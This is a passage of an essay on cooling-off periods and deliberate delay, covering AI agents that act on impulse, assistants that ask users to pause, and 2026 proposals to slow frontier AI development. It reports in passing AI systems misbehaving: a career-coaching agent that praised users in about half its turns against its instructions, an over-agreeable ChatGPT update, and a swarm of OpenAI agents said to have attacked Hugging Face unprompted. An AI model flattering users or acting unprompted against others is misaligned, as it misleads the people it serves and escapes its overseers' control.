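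Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021) reported 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, down 72% from the quarter before. Part of the drop was a matter of timing, because some couples had hurried to divorce before the rule began, and the wait delayed divorces requested in January until February or later. *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* estimates that the rule cut registered divorces by about 2.6 million a year. The recorded fall was smaller, from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption about how many couples would have divorced without the rule. By 2023 the number of registered divorces had risen again by nearly half a million.

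A fall in divorces does not necessarily mean that people are making better decisions. In *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021), from the state newspaper China Daily, a counsellor describes a client who still divorced but was glad of the time to end the marriage calmly. The scholar Ke Li told The New York Times (2021) that unhappy people will find a way out even if the law puts hurdles in front of them.

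China's 30-day wait for a divorce may be dangerous for someone with a violent spouse. The rule also lets the violent spouse stop the divorce by withdrawing or failing to turn up. The victim can still go to court, where the wait does not apply, but a court case takes longer and Chinese judges often refuse a first petition. A cooling-off period for a joint decision gives power to whoever wants things to stay as they are. A fairer rule would let victims of violence skip the wait and would not let one spouse's absence cancel the other's application.

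### An impulse carried out by an agent

Most everyday decisions have natural waiting periods but no legal ones. Suppose someone watching videos at eleven at night decides to buy a puppy. The decision matters morally because a dog that its owner did not really want may spend years alone or end up in a shelter.

| Step | By hand | What the pause allows | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | An evening of reading about breeds and breeders | Learning what the dog will cost and how much exercise it needs | The agent reads the pages and reports a name and a price |
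| Filling in a form | The breeder asks who will be at home during the day | Facing a question the buyer had not considered | The agent answers from the buyer's calendar |
| Paying | The buyer finds a card and approves the sum in a banking app | Seeing the price again | The agent uses a permission from weeks ago |
| Waiting for a reply | The breeder answers in the morning | Sleeping on it | The breeder's own agent accepts at once |

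Nobody designed these pauses to make people reflect, and retailers were removing them long before AI. Amazon patented one-click ordering in 1999. But retailers can shorten only their own part of the process. An agent can shorten all of it, and can do the same for decisions that involve no retailer. A person who wants to resign after a bad meeting no longer has to write the letter, and many people calm down while writing it.

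The agent may read more about the breed than the buyer ever would, and one sentence telling the buyer that the dog needs two hours of exercise a day could do more good than an evening of browsing. The buyer misses that information if the agent reports only that it has placed the order. Some pauses also remain because the buyer has to do something in person. In England, licensed breeders may show a puppy to a buyer only together with its mother, and software can't make that visit for the buyer. Few people yet let agents buy things unattended, so it is still unclear how often people will act on impulse through them.

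Regulators have started to consider such purchases. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. The CMA has also researched agents that act for consumers. According to *UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them* (2026), the risks it names include costly mistakes by agents acting alone and people relying too much on flawed systems. The CMA considers that consumer law applies whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* lists cancellation rights among the rights at stake.

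Keeping the right to cancel will not help buyers much if the notice of it reaches only their agents. Sovern's survey suggests that even buyers who get the notice themselves often need someone to tell them about the right aloud. But an agent can also remind its user on day 13 and send the form, which would remove most of the effort that now keeps people from withdrawing.

### Limits, confirmations and cancel windows

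Payment systems for agents are designed mainly to prove that the user gave permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard announced in 2025, lets a user sign for specific items at a specific price. Users can also sign an instruction in advance, such as a maximum price for concert tickets, for the agent to follow while they are away. A signature protects the user from an agent that buys the wrong thing and the seller from a buyer who denies having ordered it. But an agent can have a valid signature for a purchase the user hasn't thought through, such as a puppy bought on impulse.

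A spending limit is the simplest protection against haste. It has to apply to the total over a week or month, because otherwise ten small purchases could together exceed it. It also covers only money, so it would not stop someone from hastily sending a resignation letter.

Asking the user to confirm every action covers those cases but soon leads to approval fatigue, in which people click yes without reading. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and the user would on reflection refuse one request in 400, the user sees a bad request only about once every ten days, after hundreds of harmless ones. The professional code reviewers who silently approved about half of all changes had a similar problem. Each request is more likely to get attention if the agent asks only about high-stakes actions, but somebody must first decide which actions those are.

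The agent could also accept the order but hold it for a while so that the user can still cancel. Gmail does this with email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough to notice a missing attachment but not to calm down. An agent could hold an angry message until morning and send an urgent one at once.

The agent can also require a second yes before it acts. The difference is large if people behave as Harrison found. In an invented example, users come to regret ten of 100 held orders. If only half of the regretful users cancel, a cancel window stops five bad orders without losing any good ones. A second yes would stop all ten, but if a fifth of the other users forget to answer, it also loses 18 orders that people wanted. Requiring a second yes is therefore worth it only if a regretted order does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a lost one, which is unlikely for socks but quite likely for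 a puppy.

Either design helps people other than the user only if they know about the delay. If DOGE's grant terminations had taken effect 30 days after the scholars received their letters, the scholars could have objected before losing any money. A 30-day delay that the scholars didn't know about would have given only the officials a chance to reconsider.

### Rules that bind a later self

An agent can also make people less impulsive. If it buys the week's food from a list that its user wrote on Sunday, it won't add chocolate on impulse, and it can keep to a budget that the user would have ignored. Acting fast does no harm here because the user has already done the thinking. But the user has to trust the agent to serve their interests, and the CMA warns that companies may build agents that steer people towards worse deals.

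A plan made on Sunday is also of little use if the user can overrule it in a second on Friday night. British gambling rules deal with this by applying a lower deposit limit as soon as possible but a higher one only after at least 24 hours, and only if the gambler confirms it again. The same rule would suit an agent, which could accept stricter instructions at once and delay looser ones.

People who want to avoid the rule can switch to another agent, much as gun buyers near a state border can drive across it. British gamblers can stop themselves from switching sites by joining GAMSTOP, a register that excludes them from all licensed gambling sites for at least six months. A similar register for agents would have to cover every company that offers an agent, and it would give those companies a list of people who have trouble controlling themselves.

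A person's earlier decision may not always deserve to override a later one. Someone who told an agent in January never to lend money to his brother may learn in June that the brother needs a deposit for a flat by that night. He now knows something he didn't know in January, but to an outsider, a good reason and a strong impulse can look the same. For guns, Minnesota let a third person decide, and a user could likewise name a friend who can lift the rule.

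An instruction given in advance can outlast the situation it was made for, as the bombing order of July 1945 did. Travellers who tell an agent to book a certain flight whenever the fare falls below £200 may have forgotten the instruction by the time it does. The agent could let each instruction lapse after a few months unless the user renews it.

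## AI assistants that ask their users to pause

An agent that holds an order until morning gives its user time but nothing new to think about. An assistant can also raise a point before it acts, without refusing the request. Suppose a head teacher has just broken up a fight and tells an assistant to write to a boy's parents to say that he is excluded from school for a week.

| What the assistant can do | In this case | What it might change |
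|---|---|---|
| Ask about the aim | Ask whether she wants to punish him or to keep another pupil safe | Another measure may serve the aim better |
| Name those affected | Mention that a parent will have to stay at home with him | She may not have thought of the parent |
| State the strongest objection | Point out that nobody has heard the boy's account | She may have the facts wrong |
| Suggest waiting | Offer to send the letter at four o'clock | Her anger may pass |
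| Ask for confirmation | Show her the letter and ask whether to send it | She may spot a slip in the wording |

Pointing out something users have overlooked probably helps more than asking them to confirm a decision. In the laboratory, people who answered a moral dilemma twice mostly gave the same answer both times, so asking the head to confirm the letter would rarely change her decision. But many of the hurried seminarians had not realised that the man in the doorway might need help, and an assistant can correct that kind of oversight in one sentence.

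### What developers have published

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that when a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons instead of giving her an answer. OpenAI promised this behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions", which would not include an official's decision to cut grants. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These do little about haste, because a user can give an order in the first minute, before any reminder appears.

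OpenAI's broader rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI said that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while controlling its side effects on the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update on handling false or unsupported premises. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. It has five organising values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and revised guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements.

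Clarifying questions mainly help the model carry out what the user wants. If an assistant asks the head teacher which of two boys called Daniel she means, it will exclude the boy she meant, but she is no more likely to ask herself whether exclusion is fair. Correcting a false premise can do more. If the school's rules don't allow exclusion for a first offence, telling her so is more useful than asking her to pause.

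In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken but to respect the principal's decision. Claude may also propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unnecessary stops, for example by making its choices easy to reverse. But Claude should be especially careful about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

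This puts the pause before the irreversible step, but such steps can be hard to recognise. An agent will easily detect that deleting a database is destructive, but it may not detect that a routine letter could lead to a pupil losing his place at a school.

### Making people think first

Friction is a delay or extra effort that someone deliberately places between wanting to do something and doing it. In an influential experiment on friction in the use of AI, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people decide how to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw both the advice and an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

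That experiment tested whether people accept an AI's answer too easily. A principal who gives a hasty order has a different problem, because the mistaken idea is the principal's own. In later experiments, people worked out a position for themselves, which is a little closer to the principal's situation.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week and then to judge, without AI, whether eight short passages on the topic contained errors. One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the AI acted only as a tutor and would not write text for people until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A fourth group also began with the tutor, but each person was scheduled to get full access after the time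 it had taken someone in the third group to earn it, regardless of their own progress.

| Group | Writing time | Time judging passages | Prompts to the AI | Essay text matching the AI's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | | |
| Chatbot from the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 3.4 | 47% |
| Unlocked by own draft | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 7.7 | 27% |
| Unlocked on another's schedule | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 5.4 | 25% |

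Engage-to-Unlock writers spent nearly five minutes longer than chatbot users on the essay and nearly five minutes less on judging the passages. Their judgements were about as accurate, so they had not simply rushed. They also asked the AI more than the people on a borrowed schedule did, and judged the passages about three minutes faster. Both groups copied about the same amount from the AI, much less than chatbot users did. The timed restriction alone therefore seems to have been enough to reduce copying, while engagement seems to have helped mainly with judging the passages later.

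The fourth group is a flawed control, however. Su and colleagues recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random. Of its 94 members, 34 never received full access before they submitted their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault. Everyone in the group could also talk to the tutor, so it did not isolate the effect of waiting.

Engage-to-Unlock users included fewer counterclaims in their essays than chatbot users did, which is a less encouraging result for moral reflection. The chatbot users may have copied counterclaims from the AI. It may also matter that the unlocking rule required a position and an argument for it, but no objection, since people who have just defended a view may be less inclined to look for reasons against it. A version for moral decisions could ask the user to name someone who would object.

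Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six kinds of friction in short writing tasks. One chatbot answered only with Socratic questions, which challenge the user's assumptions. Another blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard. All six made people work longer and feel that the writing was more their own. Holding down the keys stopped people from copying the answer but didn't make them think about the topic, so feeling more ownership is not good evidence that someone has reflected more.

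Friction can also come at a bad time. Zhi and colleagues (2026) varied when people got access to an AI and how long they had for a critical thinking task. According to Su and colleagues' summary, early access helped people who were short of time but could harm the performance of those who had enough. According to Chen and Gero, early access could anchor people to the information and positions they saw first. An assistant that holds back help to make a hurried user think may therefore disadvantage the people who gain most from early help. It would do better to check first whether the deadline is real. If the head teacher could just as well send the letter tomorrow, she has enough time to think before the assistant drafts anything.

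### Slower answers

Developers could also slow the assistant down. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each of an AI's answers to begin. Some had to produce new material, such as a slogan, while others had to give advice, for example to a friend considering becoming a full-time artist.

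The delay did not noticeably change how people used the AI. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, even though the same model wrote all of them. Participants often took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A delay like this could therefore make users trust a poor answer more without making them think any harder.

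### An AI career guide and a written form

Serena Soh and colleagues ran a more demanding test, comparing reflection guided by an AI with reflection alone. In two studies, they gave young Americans four days of exercises about their careers. Participants had to choose a goal, pick an obstacle and a strategy, plan three steps, and imagine their future selves. Half discussed the exercises with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly identical questions on a form. The first study had 165 students. The second recruited 277 people from across the country, and 224 of them finished.

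In the second study, people who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than people who wrote alone. They also reported a weaker sense of meaning in life. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients between about 0.04 and 0.08. The two groups wrote almost the same number of words, so the agent's users had not simply done less.

More doubt can be a good result. Someone who discovers a good reason against a career should become less sure of it, and a month later, people who used the agent were more flexible and exploring a wider range of careers. But they had also explored their chosen direction in less depth, which would be surprising if the agent had made them think harder.

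*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) then examined all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies to see whether the agent had followed its instructions and whether its behaviour could explain the doubt. Two people coded a sample, and AI models that agreed well with them labelled the rest.

| What the agent's instructions asked for | What it did |
|---|---|
| Replies of one or two sentences (second study) | Kept to this in 72% of turns |
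| No automatic validation of what the user says (second study) | Praised or reassured in 52% of turns |
| "Gently challenging" questions (second study) | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |
| No instruction to challenge (first study) | Challenged in 1.1% of turns |

The instruction to challenge people seems to have had no effect. More than half of the participants in the second study went through the programme without being challenged. The human coders agreed least about what counted as a challenge, but challenges would still be rare if the count were off by a factor of three. The published rules about raising concerns may well work better in newer models that companies have trained to follow them. Still, developers can't assume that an assistant will raise objections just because they instruct it to.

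The agent was much better at asking for decisions. Its instructions were to get participants to settle on something at each stage, and in the second study it asked each person for a decision about ten times. People answered without deciding 15% of the time, and the agent nearly always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded them less firmly than other commitments (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3).

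People who received more demands ended the study with more doubt. A participant one standard deviation above average in demands was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in doubt, after allowing for their doubt at the start. This was the only reliable result among 32 tests on 107 people, and it was not significant in the smaller first study. The agent pressed people more often when they hesitated, so their own indecision may explain part of the link. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data rather than a proven cause.

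The trial suggests that an assistant should ask people to wait only once. It does not show that asking them to wait is harmful, because this agent pushed people to decide. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent accept "I'm not sure" as an answer and never praise an option while asking someone to choose, which this one did in nearly half of its demands. To challenge users' thinking, they suggest using a second AI model only to raise one counterpoint per session, so that designers can check whether it did.

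The written form is also a serious alternative to the assistant. It covered the same decisions, cost almost nothing, and people who used it felt at least as settled. A school could get the head teacher to consider the boy's account by adding a box for it to the exclusion form.

### A checklist for scientists

In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a more formal pause for researchers who use AI. They argue that AI has sped up producing scientific ideas far more than justifying them. One of their examples is a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, written as some 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, but expect that understanding it may take years.

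Under the proposal, a researcher stops before an AI's contribution takes on a new role, such as when a suggestion becomes a method or a result becomes a claim in a paper. The letters of PAUSE stand for five steps:

1. Pin down the claim.
2. Ask and challenge.
3. Uncover assumptions and alternatives.
4. Scrutinise the evidence.
5. Exercise judgement.

The researcher then records a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer the contribution. A researcher who defers also writes down what is still missing and when to look at the contribution again. The pause should be longer when the decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, or when the field is unfamiliar.

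In this scheme the person controls the pause, whereas users of the career agent had to answer to the agent. The scheme also accepts "defer" as a proper outcome, which the career agent did not. But the proposal is untested, and its fourth step is harder to apply to moral questions. Celik and Al-Hashimi insist that an AI's criticism of its own work can't replace a check against a source, a test or an observation. The nearest moral equivalent is to ask the people affected, which takes as long as they need to answer.

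### The missing moral experiment

Almost none of this research measures moral decisions. Participants planned careers, swapped ingredients, invented slogans and wrote about working hours. Nobody recorded whether a pause made participants notice someone they were about to harm, or changed what they did.

Nepal and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and others in which flattering AI answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. An assistant's manner can therefore affect how people treat one another, though this evidence of harm from agreement doesn't show that challenging users would help them.

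In experiments where people delegated a die-roll report to a machine, they cheated much more when they could leave the lie unstated. A useful question might therefore be one that makes the user either state the lie or give it up. For example, an assistant told only to maximise profit could ask, "Do you want me to report a higher number than you rolled?" Researchers could test this with the same game by giving some participants that question, some a delay of the same length, and some neither.

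### Paternalism

An assistant that questions a legal request may seem paternalistic, interfering with an adult's choice for their own good as if they were a child. It also usually has very little information about the user's life. Someone who has spent two years deciding to leave a marriage may ask in a single line for help with the letter. Suggesting that she sleep on it assumes she has only just started thinking about leaving.

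John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge may hold him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows of the danger, he should be free to take the risk. This answers part of the question of when an assistant should ask a user to pause. On Mill's view, the assistant may tell her something she probably doesn't know, and should then do as she asks. It has less reason to urge her to reflect on facts she already knows.

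The paternalism objection also applies only to choices that mainly affect the user, and most of the cases that motivate the argument about pace, such as cancelled grants and bombing targets, are decisions about other people. If an assistant mentions the boy's parents to the head teacher, she might find it annoying or presumptuous, but it wouldn't be paternalistic, because the assistant is speaking up for their sake rather than hers.

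An assistant can also give too much help with reflection, even when the user wants that help. *Reflective Agency*, a 2025 study of six AI journalling apps and how people respond to them, found that automating reflection too much can erode a person's agency. A user who always lets the assistant list the people a decision affects may stop trying to identify them herself.

### Flattery and steering

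An assistant trained to please may ask a good question and then praise whatever answer it gets, so that the pause is only for show. The career agent praised people about half the time, whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or barely answering. Flattery has been a persistent problem. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and according to Releasebot, it was still reducing flattering language for users of its free and cheapest plans in October 2026. In the career trial, people who received more praise did no worse than others, but none of them were asking for approval to harm someone.

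An assistant that objects to a request applies somebody's values. It has to choose which affected people to mention and which objection is strongest, and people disagree about both. For example, an assistant asked to help cancel humanities grants could mention the scholars who would lose their fellowships or the taxpayers who would save money. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which an opinionated AI writing assistant shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. One popular assistant could put the same objection to millions of people, far more than a friend with strong views would reach.

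Open questions leave more room for the user's values than ready-made objections do. "Who else will this affect?" favours neither the scholars nor the taxpayers, although a user in a hurry can ignore it more easily than an objection. An organisation could also choose the questions itself and publish them, so that outsiders could see what its staff have to consider.

### Switching to a tool that doesn't ask

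Users who dislike the questions can use another assistant. People in Buçinca's experiment disliked the designs that worked best. Participants in the Engage-to-Unlock study did not report more disruption than chatbot users, but they were paid $30, and the researchers blocked them from pasting in text from other chatbots. Neither experiment shows what people would do if they could freely choose their tools.

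An employer can remove that choice. A hospital, for example, could require its staff to use an assistant that asks about consent. This works only if the organisation wants impatient staff to slow down, because its managers choose the software. When the organisation itself wants speed, as the Transportation Department did, only an outside rule, like the legal cooling-off periods, could require the pause.

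### Whether a questioning assistant is still obedient

An assistant that raises one objection and then carries out the order still does what its user asks. It also doesn't need moral aims of its own to object if the user told it beforehand to argue the other side, as a minister might tell an adviser to do. But if it keeps asking the user to reconsider until they give up, it has in effect refused.

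The case is less clear when the user never asked for objections. OpenAI explains that its models can receive conflicting instructions from the company, from developers who build on the models, and from users. An assistant that questions a user because OpenAI told it to is obeying OpenAI, though the user may see it as a tool with opinions of its own.

A question also protects people less than a refusal would. An assistant that asks once and then obeys would still cheat for anyone who said yes, which most of the human agents in the die-roll experiments did not do. If ChatGPT had asked Justin Fox what he meant by "at all" before it sorted the humanities grants, he would have had to think for a moment, but he could still have answered and cancelled the same grants.

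## Slow institutions and proposals to slow AI development

A user can ignore an AI assistant's request to wait, but some political institutions can make a government wait by requiring a second vote, an election or an inquiry before a decision takes effect. These delays last months or years, long enough to discover facts and hear from those affected. In 2026, AI executives, their employees and some members of Congress proposed delaying AI development.

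| Institution | Length of delay | What people did with the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | No fixed limit | Up to the senators | The Senate agrees, or the bill dies |
| House of Lords | About a year (two years before 1949) | Up to the government and its opponents | The Commons passes the bill again |
| Swedish constitutional amendments | Usually at least nine months | Hold a general election | A second vote on the same text |
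| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Seven months, 1974–75 | Rank experiments by risk and design safeguards | Agreement at a conference |
| Warnock Committee | Two years, then six more before a law | Take evidence, propose a limit, argue about it | An Act of Parliament in 1990 |

### Second chambers

The best-known case for a slow legislature is in *Federalist* 62 and 63 (1788), two essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution, usually attributed to James Madison. Madison argued that large single assemblies tend to give way to "sudden and violent passions", so a bill should need the consent of a second, smaller body. Senators would serve six-year terms, so they could resist a popular mood until it passed. He thought Athens had condemned citizens to death one day and voted them statues the next because it lacked such a check.

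Waiting periods for handguns apply the same theory to individuals, but they have a fixed length, while the Constitution sets no limit on how long the Senate can hold up a bill. Madison also expected senators to learn more about legislation because they would serve longer.

The British House of Lords could block most bills permanently until the Parliament Act of 1911 limited it to delaying them for two years. A second Act in 1949 cut the delay to about one year. After that, the Commons can pass a bill without the Lords' consent, though it has done so only seven times.

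People have used this time very differently. In 1912 the government introduced a bill to give Ireland its own parliament, and the Lords held it up until September 1914. Unionists in Ulster spent those years forming a militia and smuggling in about 25,000 rifles, so by the end of the delay Ireland was closer to civil war. In 1998 the Lords rejected an equal age of consent for gay men. The government answered one of the objections with a new bill that also made it a crime for adults in positions of trust, such as teachers, to have sex with young people in their care. The Lords rejected this bill too, but it became law in 2000.

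### Two votes and an election

Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election between the votes. The proposal normally has to reach parliament at least nine months before the election, although a committee can waive this by a five-sixths majority. A third of the members can also force a referendum on election day, but they have never done so.

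Unlike an ordinary waiting period, the election lets voters replace the people who will make the final decision. The Swedish rule guarantees an opportunity for public debate, but voters may be focused on other issues. Parliament approved an amendment allowing tighter limits on the freedom of association of terrorist groups before the September 2022 election, and approved it again that November. The campaign in between was mostly about crime, energy prices and immigration.

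### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put off the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses.

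As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed for a new safeguard, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then had to breed them. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the scientists it funded in June 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as no evidence of danger appeared.

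The organisers had kept germ warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the programme. They wanted to work out how to do the experiments safely, and they left others to decide what the technique should be used for. Berg's moratorium therefore provided time for safety engineering, and its success is weak evidence that a pause can settle a moral disagreement. It also had unusual advantages, because few laboratories could do the work and almost no one was selling anything made with it yet.

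In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents from outside science, including a nurse and a former mayor who ran an oil business, heard the evidence. After meeting for about six months, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed.

### The 14-day rule

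The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, and it soon became clear that researchers would have spare human embryos to study. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. In 1984 her committee of 16 recommended allowing research under licence until 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that. The primitive streak, the first trace of the body's long axis, appears at about 15 days, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins.

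Three members of the Warnock committee opposed all research on embryos, and many MPs agreed with them. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned it, but the bill ran out of time. Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority to hold researchers to Warnock's 14-day limit. In April 1990 doctors in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. Later that month the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days.

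Some opponents thought scientists had won by lobbying, especially by calling the early embryo a "pre-embryo". But MPs had also learned what the research could do for families with inherited diseases, which few of them had known in 1985. If Powell's bill had not run out of time, the research behind those pregnancies would have been illegal.

The 14-day limit worked partly because at first it did not prevent any research that was technically possible. Nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on growing embryos past 14 days, and in 2024 the British regulator recommended a limit of 28 days. Without settling what an embryo is owed, Warnock's committee found a limit that people who disagreed about that question could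 accept for the time being, which put off the harder argument about later embryos for more than thirty years.

### Why a task matters

The Irish bill and Warnock's inquiry both gave people two years or more. But the Commons can use the Parliament Act only if it passes essentially the same bill again, which gives the government a reason not to improve the bill during the delay. Sweden's rule also requires identical wording. By contrast, Warnock's committee had to produce a new proposal, and Berg's colleagues had to work out which experiments were dangerous.

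Tying a pause to a task also gives people a reason to end it. The biologists could resume work once they had safeguards. If they had chosen a date instead, they might have resumed without safeguards or kept waiting after they had them.

Citizens' assemblies delay a decision so that a group of people can study it first. A public body selects the members at random, as for a jury, but so that they mirror the population. They hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly had 99 members and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and 64% of its members voted to allow it early in pregnancy for any reason. Critics had called the assembly a way for politicians to avoid the issue. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban.

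Politicians can also block a proposal by inventing a task that has to be finished first. After the Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, the Lords decided to hear their own evidence and never finished hearing it.

### Whom slowness helps

Delay protects existing arrangements, including unjust ones. The House of Representatives passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime in January 1922. Southern senators blocked it with a filibuster, talking until its supporters gave up, and did the same to other anti-lynching bills in 1935 and 1938. By the Tuskegee Institute's count, mobs lynched more than 200 people between the first and last of these filibusters. Congress did not pass such a law until 2022. In 1964 opponents held up the Civil Rights Act in the Senate for about 60 working days, until 71 senators voted to end the debate.

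Madison did not design the filibuster, and in *Federalist* 58 he warned that requiring more than a majority would hand power to a minority. But his own argument for slowing legislation has the same weakness, because he worried much more about laws that people pass in a passion and regret than about laws that they need and don't pass. The senators who blocked the anti-lynching bills had plenty of time to reflect, and the victims of lynching had no say in how long they took.

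Slow institutions can also act very fast in emergencies, when passions are strongest. In November 1974, bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. Within eight days, both Houses of Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which let police hold suspects for up to a week without charge. The government called it temporary, but Parliament kept renewing it or replacing it with similar Acts until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In August 1964, the US Senate voted 88 to 2 to let President Johnson use force in Vietnam, three days after a reported attack on American ships that probably never happened. A few weeks of investigation would have cast serious doubt on the report. Having a second chamber made no difference because the senators did not choose to wait.

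### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks political institutions are too slow for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If legislatures can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow AI down.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) suggests that the letter's cautious wording reflected the regulatory climate, since the government had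 recently forced both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories requested preparations for a future slowdown, not a slowdown now. They wrote that the world may need to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian countries.

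Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. The biologists' moratorium also illustrates this case for using a pause to do a specific task.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law with five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

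A fixed wait works as a speed limit if a company can't begin its next model until the wait is over. An example with invented numbers shows why.

| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 days | 18 | 11 | 3.3 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four models a year, however fast AI makes the work. But the real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because staff could continue the research with the previous model during the wait.

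Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would halt the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress.

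OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing their safeguards were good enough. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

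### Time for what?

Most of these plans seek time for safety engineering.

| Proposal | Main use of the time | Place for moral deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Risks, security, oversight | None stated in the passages above |
| Amodei's essays | Alignment, security, testing | One sentence on public deliberation |
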